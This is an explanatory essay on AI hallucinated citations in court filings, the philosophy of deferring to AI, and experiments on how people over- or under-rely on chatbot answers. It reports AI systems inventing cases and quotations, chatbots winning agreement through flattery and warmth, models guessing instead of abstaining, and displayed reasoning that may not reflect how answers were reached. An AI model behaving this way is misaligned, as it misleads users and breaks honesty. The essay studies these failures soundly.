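Courts are a good place to look for invented citations, because each side has a strong reason to check the other's. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most such incidents since then have involved people representing themselves.

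The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented citations or other false material. A copy from May 2026 had 1,455 cases. Vaquill, a legal technology company, found 2,184 in it on 12 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

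These are counts of decisions, and they are weak evidence of how often AI invents a case. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that no judge mentioned in a decision. It also includes some decisions where a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

Dividing by the number of court cases doesn't help much. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares an earlier count of 955 American cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, which gives one in about 41,000. But many of those 40 million will have involved no AI, and many will have contained no legal argument for an AI to get wrong.

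Researchers can measure the rate directly by giving models legal work and checking every citation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test with about 100 drafting prompts, which produced more than 8,000 citations across several models. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, which was significantly worse than some earlier models. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one invented case:

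1 − (1 − 0.0657)^20 = 0.74

The figures of one in 41,000 and 74% can both be right. The 74% figure covers unchecked drafts from one model, while the one in 41,000 figure also reflects how often people use AI, how often they correct its output and how often anyone catches the remaining errors.

Sobel, Liu and Park looked for invalid case citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike, according to their abstract, which is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Their first explanation is that people are bad at citation too. If lawyers have always mistyped volume and page numbers, a modest number of invented cases could go unnoticed among the typos. Invented cases may still have increased, but the result suggests that they remain a small share of all faulty citations.

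The database can't show who makes the most mistakes either. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of 100 British entries to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these figures don't establish how the groups' error rates compare. Employment tribunals supply 24 of the entries, and many people appear there without a lawyer.

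Recent counts are falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is plausible. But part of the fall could reflect a delay in finding recent decisions, and judges may also have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem.

Lawyers may also be replacing errors that are easy to detect with harder ones. A program can check in seconds whether a case exists, but checking whether the case supports the argument is much harder. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. The corrected version removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but still described the cases inaccurately.

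Specialist tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering can also make such mistakes. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Whether readers open the sources

Outside court, few people seem to check sources. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

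Users often have good reason not to click on a source. Nobody needs to verify an actor's age, and some users may have checked another way or already known the answer. Still, a click rate of 1% makes it hard to rely on Google's argument in the Munich case that people can verify the answers themselves.

Thorough checking is also slow. The two students in *HalluHard* spent about an hour checking each of ten answers because they had to understand the research papers first. A reader who asked a chatbot to save time won't spend that long checking its answer.

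She could check a few claims at random instead, but this becomes less useful as systems improve. If 30% of the claims in a long answer are unsupported, three random checks have a 66% chance of finding at least one. If only 2% are unsupported, the chance is 6%. She would do better to check the claim she is about to act on, such as the dose.

Developers can make sources easier to verify by linking to the exact passage and quoting it beside the claim. A reader can compare the quotation with the claim in seconds rather than minutes, but she still has to trust that the quotation is genuine and that the next sentence on the page doesn't reverse its meaning.

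Citations can also help people who never open them. If one reader follows a link and reports an error, the developer can correct it for everyone. This works much better for popular questions than for questions that only one person will ever ask.

### When no source exists yet

A system that knows more than people will sometimes be right about something nobody has published. Under citation recall, such a finding counts as unsupported. Training a system to maximise recall would therefore discourage it from reporting discoveries, or encourage it to attach a loosely related paper to each one.

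Some new conclusions need only old sources and a visible derivation. Sánchez gives the example of an investment fund that wants to buy more of something it already holds. Whether it may do so depends on the version of the fund's rules in force that day, a clause that limits the size of any one holding, and the fund's value in a monthly report. Suppose the limit is 5%, the fund is worth $200 million and it already holds $9 million of the bond. No document says that the fund may buy another $1 million, but the documents and one line of arithmetic establish it:

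5% × $200 million − $9 million = $1 million

The reader can check each premise against its source and then check the calculation. Longer derivations are riskier. If each of ten steps is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, there is only about a 90% chance that all ten are right. The system should therefore show all the steps and say which premises come from sources and which are its own assumptions. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof.

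Claims about the physical world need data as well. Suppose a system reports that an old drug slows a disease. If it publishes its data and code, other researchers can repeat the analysis and find calculation mistakes. But they still couldn't tell whether the data are genuine, because a system that can invent a citation can also invent patient data. To check that, they would need records the system could not have written, such as hospital files or laboratory instrument logs. For an important claim, they would also want another team to repeat the study.

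Thoroughly checking a new finding takes months and far more work than opening a link, so most new findings will reach readers before anyone has done it. The system should label these findings as new until they have been checked. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a claim lacks a citation because nobody has published it or because the system failed to look for a source.

A new finding may contradict published work. A system that cites the contrary sources and explains the disagreement informs its readers better than one that omits them. For example, Cureton and colleagues identified the flawed argument in the published classification of finite simple groups, so other mathematicians can examine that argument directly.

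## When it is justified to defer to a better-informed AI

Few people open the sources behind an AI system's answer, and some answers have none. A person then has to decide whether to take the system's word. Philosophers call it deference when someone accepts a claim because of who or what makes it, without assessing the reasons. They have mostly debated deference to doctors, scientists and religious leaders, but some now apply the same arguments to AI.

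### Letting an authority's judgement replace one's own

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference to epistemic authorities, which are sources better placed than oneself to form true beliefs on a subject. According to her preemption thesis, the authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons for or against a claim, not just be added to them. The person doesn't have to forget those reasons but should stop weighing them. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who accepts the authority of the law and stops because the light is red, without weighing her hurry against the fine.

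Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, gives two ways to justify treating a source as an authority. A person can judge, after honest and careful thought, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the source than by working things out herself. Or she can judge that the beliefs she gets from it are more likely to survive her later reflection. Neither test requires the source to have a mind, and Zagzebski accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority.

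The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher writing about political authority. Suppose someone gives an authority's opinion extra weight but sometimes overrules it. She makes mistakes only as often as the authority when she follows it, but at her own higher rate when she overrules it. She can therefore match the authority's record only by following it every time.

Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash green or red. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on only 75% of trials, so they are right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

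### When the user and the AI disagree

A simple example shows the extent of Raz's argument. A user and an AI system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The user is right 70% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, with independent errors.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 665 | 35 |
| User wrong | 285 | 15 |

They disagree on 320 questions, and the AI is right on 285 of those:

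0.285 / 0.320 = 89%

The user gets 950 questions right if she always follows the AI, but only 825 if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree. Raz is right that deferring only some of the time makes her less accurate.

But her own opinion is still informative. When the two agree, the AI is wrong on only 15 of 680 questions, or about 2%. When they disagree, it is wrong 11% of the time. If she ignores her own view, she will be 95% confident in both cases. Weighing both opinions correctly leads her to the same answers, but also shows her which ones to check. If she needs to be 90% sure before she acts, she can act on the answers they agree on and look up the rest. These figures assume that their errors are independent. If she and the AI picked up the same popular misconception, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

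The philosopher Arnon Keren pointed out that she could also suspend judgement whenever they disagree. She would avoid 35 false beliefs but lose 285 true ones, so this makes sense only if a false belief is more than eight times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replied that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that a person does best by following it both in what it believes and in when it suspends judgement. With AI, that works only if the system abstains when it should, and many models still guess.

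The advice changes completely if the user recognises a kind of question on which the AI is right only half the time. If she is still right 70% of the time, the AI alone is right on 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of these questions, and she alone is right on 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

0.15 / 0.50 = 30%

She should now keep her own answer, even though the AI's overall accuracy is still 95%.

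If 50 of the 1,000 questions are of this kind, she gets 960 right by trusting herself on those and the AI on the rest, compared with 950 if she always defers. But if she mistakenly includes another 150 questions among those 50, her total falls to about 919. Whether deference is justified therefore depends on knowing where the AI fails, and a vague feeling that it might be wrong is not enough.

### Objections to preemption

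Lackey (2018) argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that preemption leaves people unable to reject an authority's absurd claims. The standard example is a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski answers that the patient is more certain that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor stops being an authority for her. Lackey replies that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with everything else she knows, which is the weighing that preemption was supposed to replace.

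A defender of preemption could say that the patient sets her own reasons aside only when deciding what dose to take, and may still use them to decide whether to trust the doctor. This reply saves the theory, but it doesn't address the hardest problem, which is how users can distinguish a system's mistakes from the surprising but true claims it will sometimes make because it knows more than people.

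In reply to Raz's argument, Lackey says that a person could get the same record by treating the authority's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs her own, and a better one by following the authority except when she knows, or is certain, that it is wrong. The figures above support the first claim. The second is true of knowledge but not of certainty, because people can be certain and mistaken. If the user overrules the AI in 40 of their 320 disagreements, she gains only if it was wrong in more than 20 of those 40. It was wrong in only 35 of the 320, so she has to be very good at spotting its errors.

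Preemption may also make it rational to follow a terrible authority. Someone raised among white supremacists could honestly conclude that the group's teachings hold up better when she reflects on them than anything she works out alone, because the group shaped how she reflects. Jäger replies in the survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022) that a leader who isn't in fact better informed was never an authority, but admits that this doesn't help people who pick the wrong leader. Lackey's later paper *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds the worry that experts may exploit the people who defer to them.

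Even a good authority may lack something that a layperson knows. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly another route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind his plan. Jäger adds that good teachers want pupils to see which of their reasons were good, not just replace them with the teacher's verdict, because a pupil who only defers can be right without understanding why.

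Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers and weighing what they say alongside other evidence, much as a jury does with expert witnesses from both sides. An adviser has to be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying on what a colleague told her. She may know the diagnosis is true, but she can't explain or defend it. A doctor who passes on an AI's diagnosis without understanding it is in much the same position.

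The philosopher Nick Leonard supports the adviser view. He argues that the opinions of people still learning a subject sometimes count too, and that preemption can't explain this. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a compromise in which experts are authorities in some circumstances and advisers in others.

The adviser view has a weakness that matters more for AI than for people. Lackey says that a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains things clearly, listens and keeps an open mind. But chatbots can do all of this very well, or appear to, while giving a wrong answer, so someone who chooses advisers by their manner could easily choose the worse one.

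### How a novice can recognise an expert

All of these views require people to find out who the experts are. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson who can't judge the subject herself should choose between two rival experts. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past record.

An AI's argument is weak evidence that its answer is true, because a model can argue fluently for a false answer. Some chatbots display the steps of their "reasoning", or a summary of it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) warns that these steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and recommends actively discouraging people from asking for such explanations. That recommendation goes too far, because readers can check a proof or a calculation however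 the model arrived at it. But an explanation they can't check shouldn't make them more confident in the answer.

Agreement among experts is evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. If a hundred followers repeat what their guru said, their agreement adds no evidence. Several AI models may likewise agree because they share the same mistakes. Benchmark scores are the closest thing models have to credentials, but benchmarks are flawed. A model has no career to protect, but it may still be biased because the company that built it profits when people use it more.

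This leaves the past record, which is probably the best of the five, because a layperson can check it without understanding the subject. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that always finishes later than its estimate, which its owner soon learns to ignore. A chatbot's users get much less feedback, since someone who receives a wrong date for a battle may never find out. They need records that testers have collected, and then they have to decide whether to trust the testers. That decision is easier if the testers are independent of the developer and publish their questions.

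*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that when experts conflict, laypeople can't reliably get from doubt to a better-justified judgement. This is more plausible for a single dispute between two experts than for an AI system with thousands of graded answers.

### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to what he calls artificial epistemic authorities. Under the definition he takes from Jäger, an authority must be substantially better placed than the person on the subject and for her purpose, and must be able and prepared to help her. The person must also correctly believe this. A small lead isn't enough, so in Jäger's example someone who is right 80% of the time isn't normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

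On some definitions, an authority must have beliefs and intend to communicate them, which would probably exclude AI. Lange argues that we have reason to reject those definitions because some AI systems already seem to work as authorities. He points to systems that are more accurate than specialists at narrow tasks and that find patterns no person could see. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) claims instead that an AI system can't have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions are. The dispute matters less to a patient than it may seem, because she can ask whether a system's answers are likely to be true without deciding whether it is an expert.

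Lange thinks preemption looks especially attractive for AI, which doesn't get tired and can improve faster than a person. But he thinks three of the usual objections to it are also stronger in the case of AI.

AI systems overlook things, as human experts do. Because a system has a good record and its workings are hidden, users may assume it has already considered whatever they know. This makes them less likely to notice what it missed than they would be with a human expert.

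People can also get stuck with a bad authority. This is harder to notice if the authority is an AI system that influences what they read and see. Lange adds that AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt as people do, but many chatbots can state how confident they are, though often badly.

A final objection to preemption is that people must set aside their own reasons and may get none in return. A human expert can usually offer better reasons, but an opaque diagnostic program gives a doctor only a conclusion. The objection is strongest for programs that output a score. A chatbot will give reasons when asked, but they may not be what produced its answer.

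Lange instead proposes a "total evidence" view, on which an AI's output is one reason among others. He still recommends deferring to a recognised artificial authority by default, but says people should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations. In an invented example, a woman asks a well-tested medical system whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain.

| Lange's condition | In the example |
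|---|---|
| The question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable | Testers checked its advice for adults, but she is asking for her baby |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | A hospital found that it often overlooks kidney disease |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | Her pharmacist says no |
| She has a reason that the system may not have considered | She takes a blood thinner and didn't mention it |

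In the last case, she may not have to choose between the system's judgment and her own. Lange suggests that a user can give the system the missing information and ask again, which Bocheński couldn't do once his instructor had taken off.

When none of the four conditions applies, Lange's user defers just as Zagzebski's would. Unlike Zagzebski's view, though, Lange's names the circumstances in which she should stop. A layperson could find out whether three of the four conditions apply, but recognising the fourth, a reason that the system has missed, takes more knowledge of the subject.

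Lange claims that his view also protects human expertise, because people have to stay alert for these exceptions. This is doubtful, because if the exceptions are rare, a doctor who follows the rule will accept nearly every answer and get little practice at judging cases herself. Lange does have a good argument for human oversight, since someone must be able to recognise the exceptions, but following his rule doesn't by itself maintain that ability.

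Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities by these standards. Narrow medical imaging programs that have passed rigorous clinical trials come closest. A general chatbot is harder to assess because it answers questions on every subject, and nobody has tested it on most of them.

### Whether a reliable system can give knowledge

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI is usually right but denies that people can gain knowledge simply by trusting it. He first distinguishes trusting a person from trusting an object. A person we trust for information must at least believe what they tell us. Pritchard thinks language models can't believe their own output because they don't understand it, which makes them more like thermometers than people.

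Even an object has to be safe to be trustworthy, and by "safe" Pritchard means that it couldn't easily have failed. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Nobody should trust this parachute, even though it is statistically reliable.

Pritchard holds that knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know that it lost, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently and made it a winner. She would know if she had read the result in a respected newspaper.

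Pritchard then argues that AI answers are unsafe, in the sense that a model that answers correctly could easily have made something up instead. His reason is that the model has learned to imitate what a well-informed person would write, and nothing in how it works is directed at truth as such. He also cites image systems that describe one picture correctly but fail on another that differs by a few pixels and looks identical to people.

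Reliabilists would reject much of this. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, a theory best known in Goldman's version. It doesn't matter to them whether the source believes what it says. Lackey describes a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately without believing in it, and suggests that reliably giving true testimony may be enough to make someone an expert. Pritchard uses the same teacher to show that pupils would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe what she taught. Both can be right, because her pupils have reason to feel deceived and also have good reason to believe what they learned from her.

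A reliabilist could also question the parachute example. A 1% failure rate is terrible for a parachute, whatever the cause. A sensible jumper would choose a parachute that barely opens each time but fails only once in a million jumps over one that opens smoothly but has a broken cord in one case out of 100. The same applies to the lottery example. A newspaper may well misprint results more often than one ticket in ten million wins, so whatever the newspaper adds to the odds, it isn't a lower risk of error. A patient who needs the right dose has more reason to care about that risk than about whether her belief counts as knowledge.

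Pritchard's argument is more useful as a warning about changing conditions. A parachute that nearly fails on every dry day may fail often on wet ones. Likewise, if a model gets a question right but fails when someone changes a name in it, its past accuracy may not carry over to new questions.

He also treats generative AI as a single source, although its answers vary greatly in safety, meaning how easily they could have been false. A good model will name the capital of France correctly however someone words the question, but its answer about an obscure person's birthday may be a lucky guess. It makes more sense to ask which kinds of answer are safe than whether generative AI as a whole is safe.

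Pritchard allows for better systems, and for knowledge gained with the help of current ones. Someone who watches for made-up answers and checks what she is told can gain knowledge, because she doesn't rely on the system's word alone. A proof that the proof checker Lean has accepted is a clear example.

### What can go wrong when many people defer

Deferring to a better-informed AI can be reasonable for each person and still have bad effects as more people do it. Four mechanisms could cause this, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

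People who defer to an AI may lose the skill they need to notice its errors. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong 2% of the time when the user agreed with it and 11% when she didn't, so her disagreement was a useful warning. If she stops practising and her accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, the AI is wrong 5% of the time whether or not she agrees, and her disagreement is no longer a warning. Deferring then looks even more sensible to her, because she has become a worse judge. Lange argues that this risk exists but doesn't measure it, though studies of people who work with AI have found some evidence of skill loss.

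Many people who defer to AI may adopt the same mistake. Shared errors are well documented, since tests have shown that different models often fail on the same questions. But the claim that a more accurate system could do more total harm than many less accurate advisers rests on arithmetic about harms that compound, such as bank runs, not on observed cases.

AI-written text may become evidence for later AI answers. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty and a website copies it, another chatbot may find the page and cite it. A reader who compares the two chatbots will think that separate sources agree. Some AI answers already draw on AI-written pages. Perplexity's product recommendations have used a network of machine-generated pages, according to one of the audits that The AI Downside summarised. This doesn't show how often a particular error spreads this way.

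If many people defer to the same AI, their opinions may become less varied, which can make the group less accurate even as each member improves. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all defer to one AI that is right 95% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, but the majority's falls from about 98% to 95%. Real groups gain less from voting because people share misconceptions. The evidence that AI makes opinions less varied is indirect. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that short stories written with a model's ideas were more alike than stories written without them, but this doesn't show that people's beliefs are converging.

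A society could reduce the last three risks by using several systems built in different ways, and by having some people work on questions without AI. Those people would sometimes be less accurate than if they deferred, but others could use their independent answers to detect shared mistakes.

### What Anthropic's constitution says about reliance

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that people will depend on AI for things they can't easily verify, as they already depend on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia. It considers this healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. Anthropic wants Claude to help create conditions in which people trust AI when trust is warranted and not otherwise.

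Another condition in the constitution is that people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the AI. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just provide it. If she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, doing all the work for her would not serve her. This condition is about what the person wants from the help. It can't replace the two conditions about reliability, because she might endorse relying on a system that is often wrong.

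The hardest requirement to meet is that a user's trust change with the system's reliability. A user who checks one answer in 50 will have checked ten after 500 questions. On average, she would find 0.5 errors in those ten if the system is right 95% of the time and 1.5 if it is right 85% of the time. She couldn't tell these accuracy rates apart from ten checks, so if the system got worse, she would probably go on trusting it as before.

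Claude can help by saying when it is unsure, but a system that misjudges a medical question may also misjudge how likely it is to be right. Users therefore need independent test results for each kind of question, not just an overall score. The user in the disagreement example could do better than always deferring only because she knew which kinds of question the AI got wrong.

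## How people rely on AI answers in practice

People can rely on an AI system too much, by accepting its wrong answers, or too little, by rejecting right answers that are better than their own. In the best experiments, researchers give people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and record which ones they accept. Trust ratings are weaker evidence, because someone who rates a system highly may still catch its mistakes.

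### Whether trust follows accuracy

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The questions were hard enough that another group of students had got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

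Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it could defend either answer, and the researchers measured whether the student came to accept it. Students saw the correct answer after every conversation. The second experiment was identical but left out this feedback, and the third again compared the conditions with and without it.

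| | Chatbot with a record of right answers | Chatbot with a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answers | trusted 67% of the time | trusted 21% of the time |
| People did not see them | trusted 38% of the time | trusted 48% of the time |

Trust followed accuracy only when people found out who had been right. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues found no real difference in trust between the two chatbots. Participants then had hardly any evidence about the chatbot's record to go on. Their own judgement on these questions was close to chance, so they couldn't use it to tell whether the chatbot was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position.

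Even with feedback, the students were better at telling the best chatbot from the worst than at judging the one in between. A chatbot that is right half the time on two-option questions does no better than chance, but the students' confidence still moved about 30 points towards its answer. A good record also made later wrong answers more persuasive. When the chatbot had been right four times and then defended a wrong answer, confidence moved 46 points towards that answer, about the same as the 45 points for right and wrong answers together. The 46-point figure is rough because only 24 students were in that situation.

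People relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation and became warier only after they saw it make mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so this doesn't mean that people would choose a chatbot over their doctor.

### Fluent and friendly answers

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer partly by how it reads. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received a false answer. Some were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when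 the assistant's style was more conversational.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that a warm chatbot led people to agree with its wrong answers more often, even though they had fact-checking tools. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers relied on surface features and judged well-formed wrong answers credible.

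Judging a text's accuracy by its style makes some sense when a person wrote it. A badly written leaflet about a drug is more likely to contain errors, because the writer probably took less care over the facts too. That link is much weaker with language models, because their guesses read as smoothly as their well-supported answers.

### How confidence comes across

A model's internal probabilities contain some information about which answers are wrong, but users normally see only its words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches users. They recorded the probability a model gave to its own answer, then had it write an explanation. A total of 301 Americans read questions with the model's explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5,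 PaLM2 and GPT-4o.

People overestimated the models' accuracy. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers they accompanied were no more accurate. The models had picked each answer before writing the explanation, so a longer explanation could not have improved it.

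The overestimate may be larger here than in everyday use. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right. A participant used to a chatbot that is right 85% of the time would have guessed too high on this set even if her expectations were reasonable. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, though, or why people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

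Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the model's explanations to open with a phrase of doubt when its internal confidence was low and a confident phrase when it was high. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Small differences in phrasing seem to matter. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

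Stating certainty as a number has been less effective. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found that neither a stated certainty of about 75% nor a colour code significantly changed people's trust in a chatbot. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results, because a good warning may change whether people accept a particular answer without changing their trust in the chatbot as a whole. A figure that stays near 75% also gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

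*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people abstain from answering less often after receiving AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate. A nurse who would have said "I don't know" and looked up a dose may instead repeat a chatbot's figure as her own answer, and her patient would have no way of knowing where it came from.

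### Visible reasoning

Lack and colleagues worry that the "reasoning" some chatbots display leads people to defer too readily, though they did not test this in an experiment. They argue that written steps resemble human thought, which makes a model seem like something people could rely on to think. People then defer to the model if they also believe it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues add that visible steps don't necessarily increase deference.

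The cited experiments tested other things, mostly explanations attached to medical programs. In one study, many clinicians failed to notice when two explanations of the same output contradicted each other. Some who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Other studies found that explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to a program's advice but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

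In experiments on skin diseases, explanations made members of the public more likely to follow an AI uncritically, including when a language model had written the explanations. Experienced primary care doctors were better at resisting the AI's wrong advice.

It is reasonable to expect visible reasoning to work similarly, but that is an inference. Reasoning steps are longer than most explanations and sometimes include false starts, which might make readers more cautious. A direct test would give two groups the same answers, some of them wrong, and show the steps to only one group. If that group accepted more of the wrong answers but no more of the right ones, Lack and colleagues would have a much stronger case for discouraging the practice.

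### Turning to AI out of distrust in people

Some people may rely on AI because they think badly of the alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. For each one, the students chose whether to ask a chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend or classmate, an adult or a priest.

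The students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. In a group of nine mainly factual situations, they chose AI 74% of the time, but they chose people more often in social and moral ones. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often in the three situations that the researchers examined closely.

The study does not fully support the claim in its title. The students had to pick one of five advisers, so anyone who distrusted three of them was likely to pick one of the other two, whatever they thought of AI. The predictions were also weak, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They were right about 61% to 71% of the time, while guessing "AI" every time would have been right about 74% of the time on average in those nine situations.

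Deferred trust is still a plausible idea. If it is right, some people turn to chatbots for reasons unrelated to how reliable the chatbots are. For example, a person who moves from a doctor to a chatbot because the doctor once misled her has learned nothing about the chatbot from that experience.

### Ignoring advice that is better than one's own

People can also rely too little on algorithms. In a 2015 paper on what they called algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, became less willing to bet on it. This happened even when they had seen the model beat a human forecaster.

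Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore found what they called algorithm appreciation. Their measure was the weight that people give to advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

When people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice, they moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, compared with 30% if they thought it came from other people. At those averages, someone who guessed 160 pounds and was advised 180 would settle on 169 in the first case and 166 in the second.

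A weight of 0.45 on the adviser's estimate can still be too low. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of the user's, and their errors are independent, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. At 0.45, the user's average squared error is about 77% higher than it would be at the best weight. So people can prefer algorithms to other people and still underuse them, because they prefer their own opinion to both.

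Professionals also underuse AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays to read, with and without predictions from an AI program that was more accurate than about two-thirds of them. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image. In the trial with written cases described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who could consult it scored only 76%. Underuse probably accounts for some of that gap, but some may also come from the prompts that the researchers carefully wrote for the model when it worked alone.

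These results are consistent with the ones on overreliance. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could barely answer the questions themselves, so they had little basis for doubting the chatbot, whereas radiologists have years of training and good reason to value their own reading. The danger is probably greatest among novices who accept too much of what an AI tells them and experts who accept too little.

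### Losing the skill to judge

Experts may lose their independent judgement if they use AI every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI program to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without the program in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

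Before the doctors began using the program, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had become used to it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the program, so something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which could mean busier doctors or healthier patients. Even with the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before they started using it. The AI may have made up for only part of the lost skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands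 of examinations, so the doctors may instead have been paying less attention because they were used to the program alerting them.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test them all without it. At the Polish centres, whether a patient was examined with AI depended on the date, so all the doctors got used to it.

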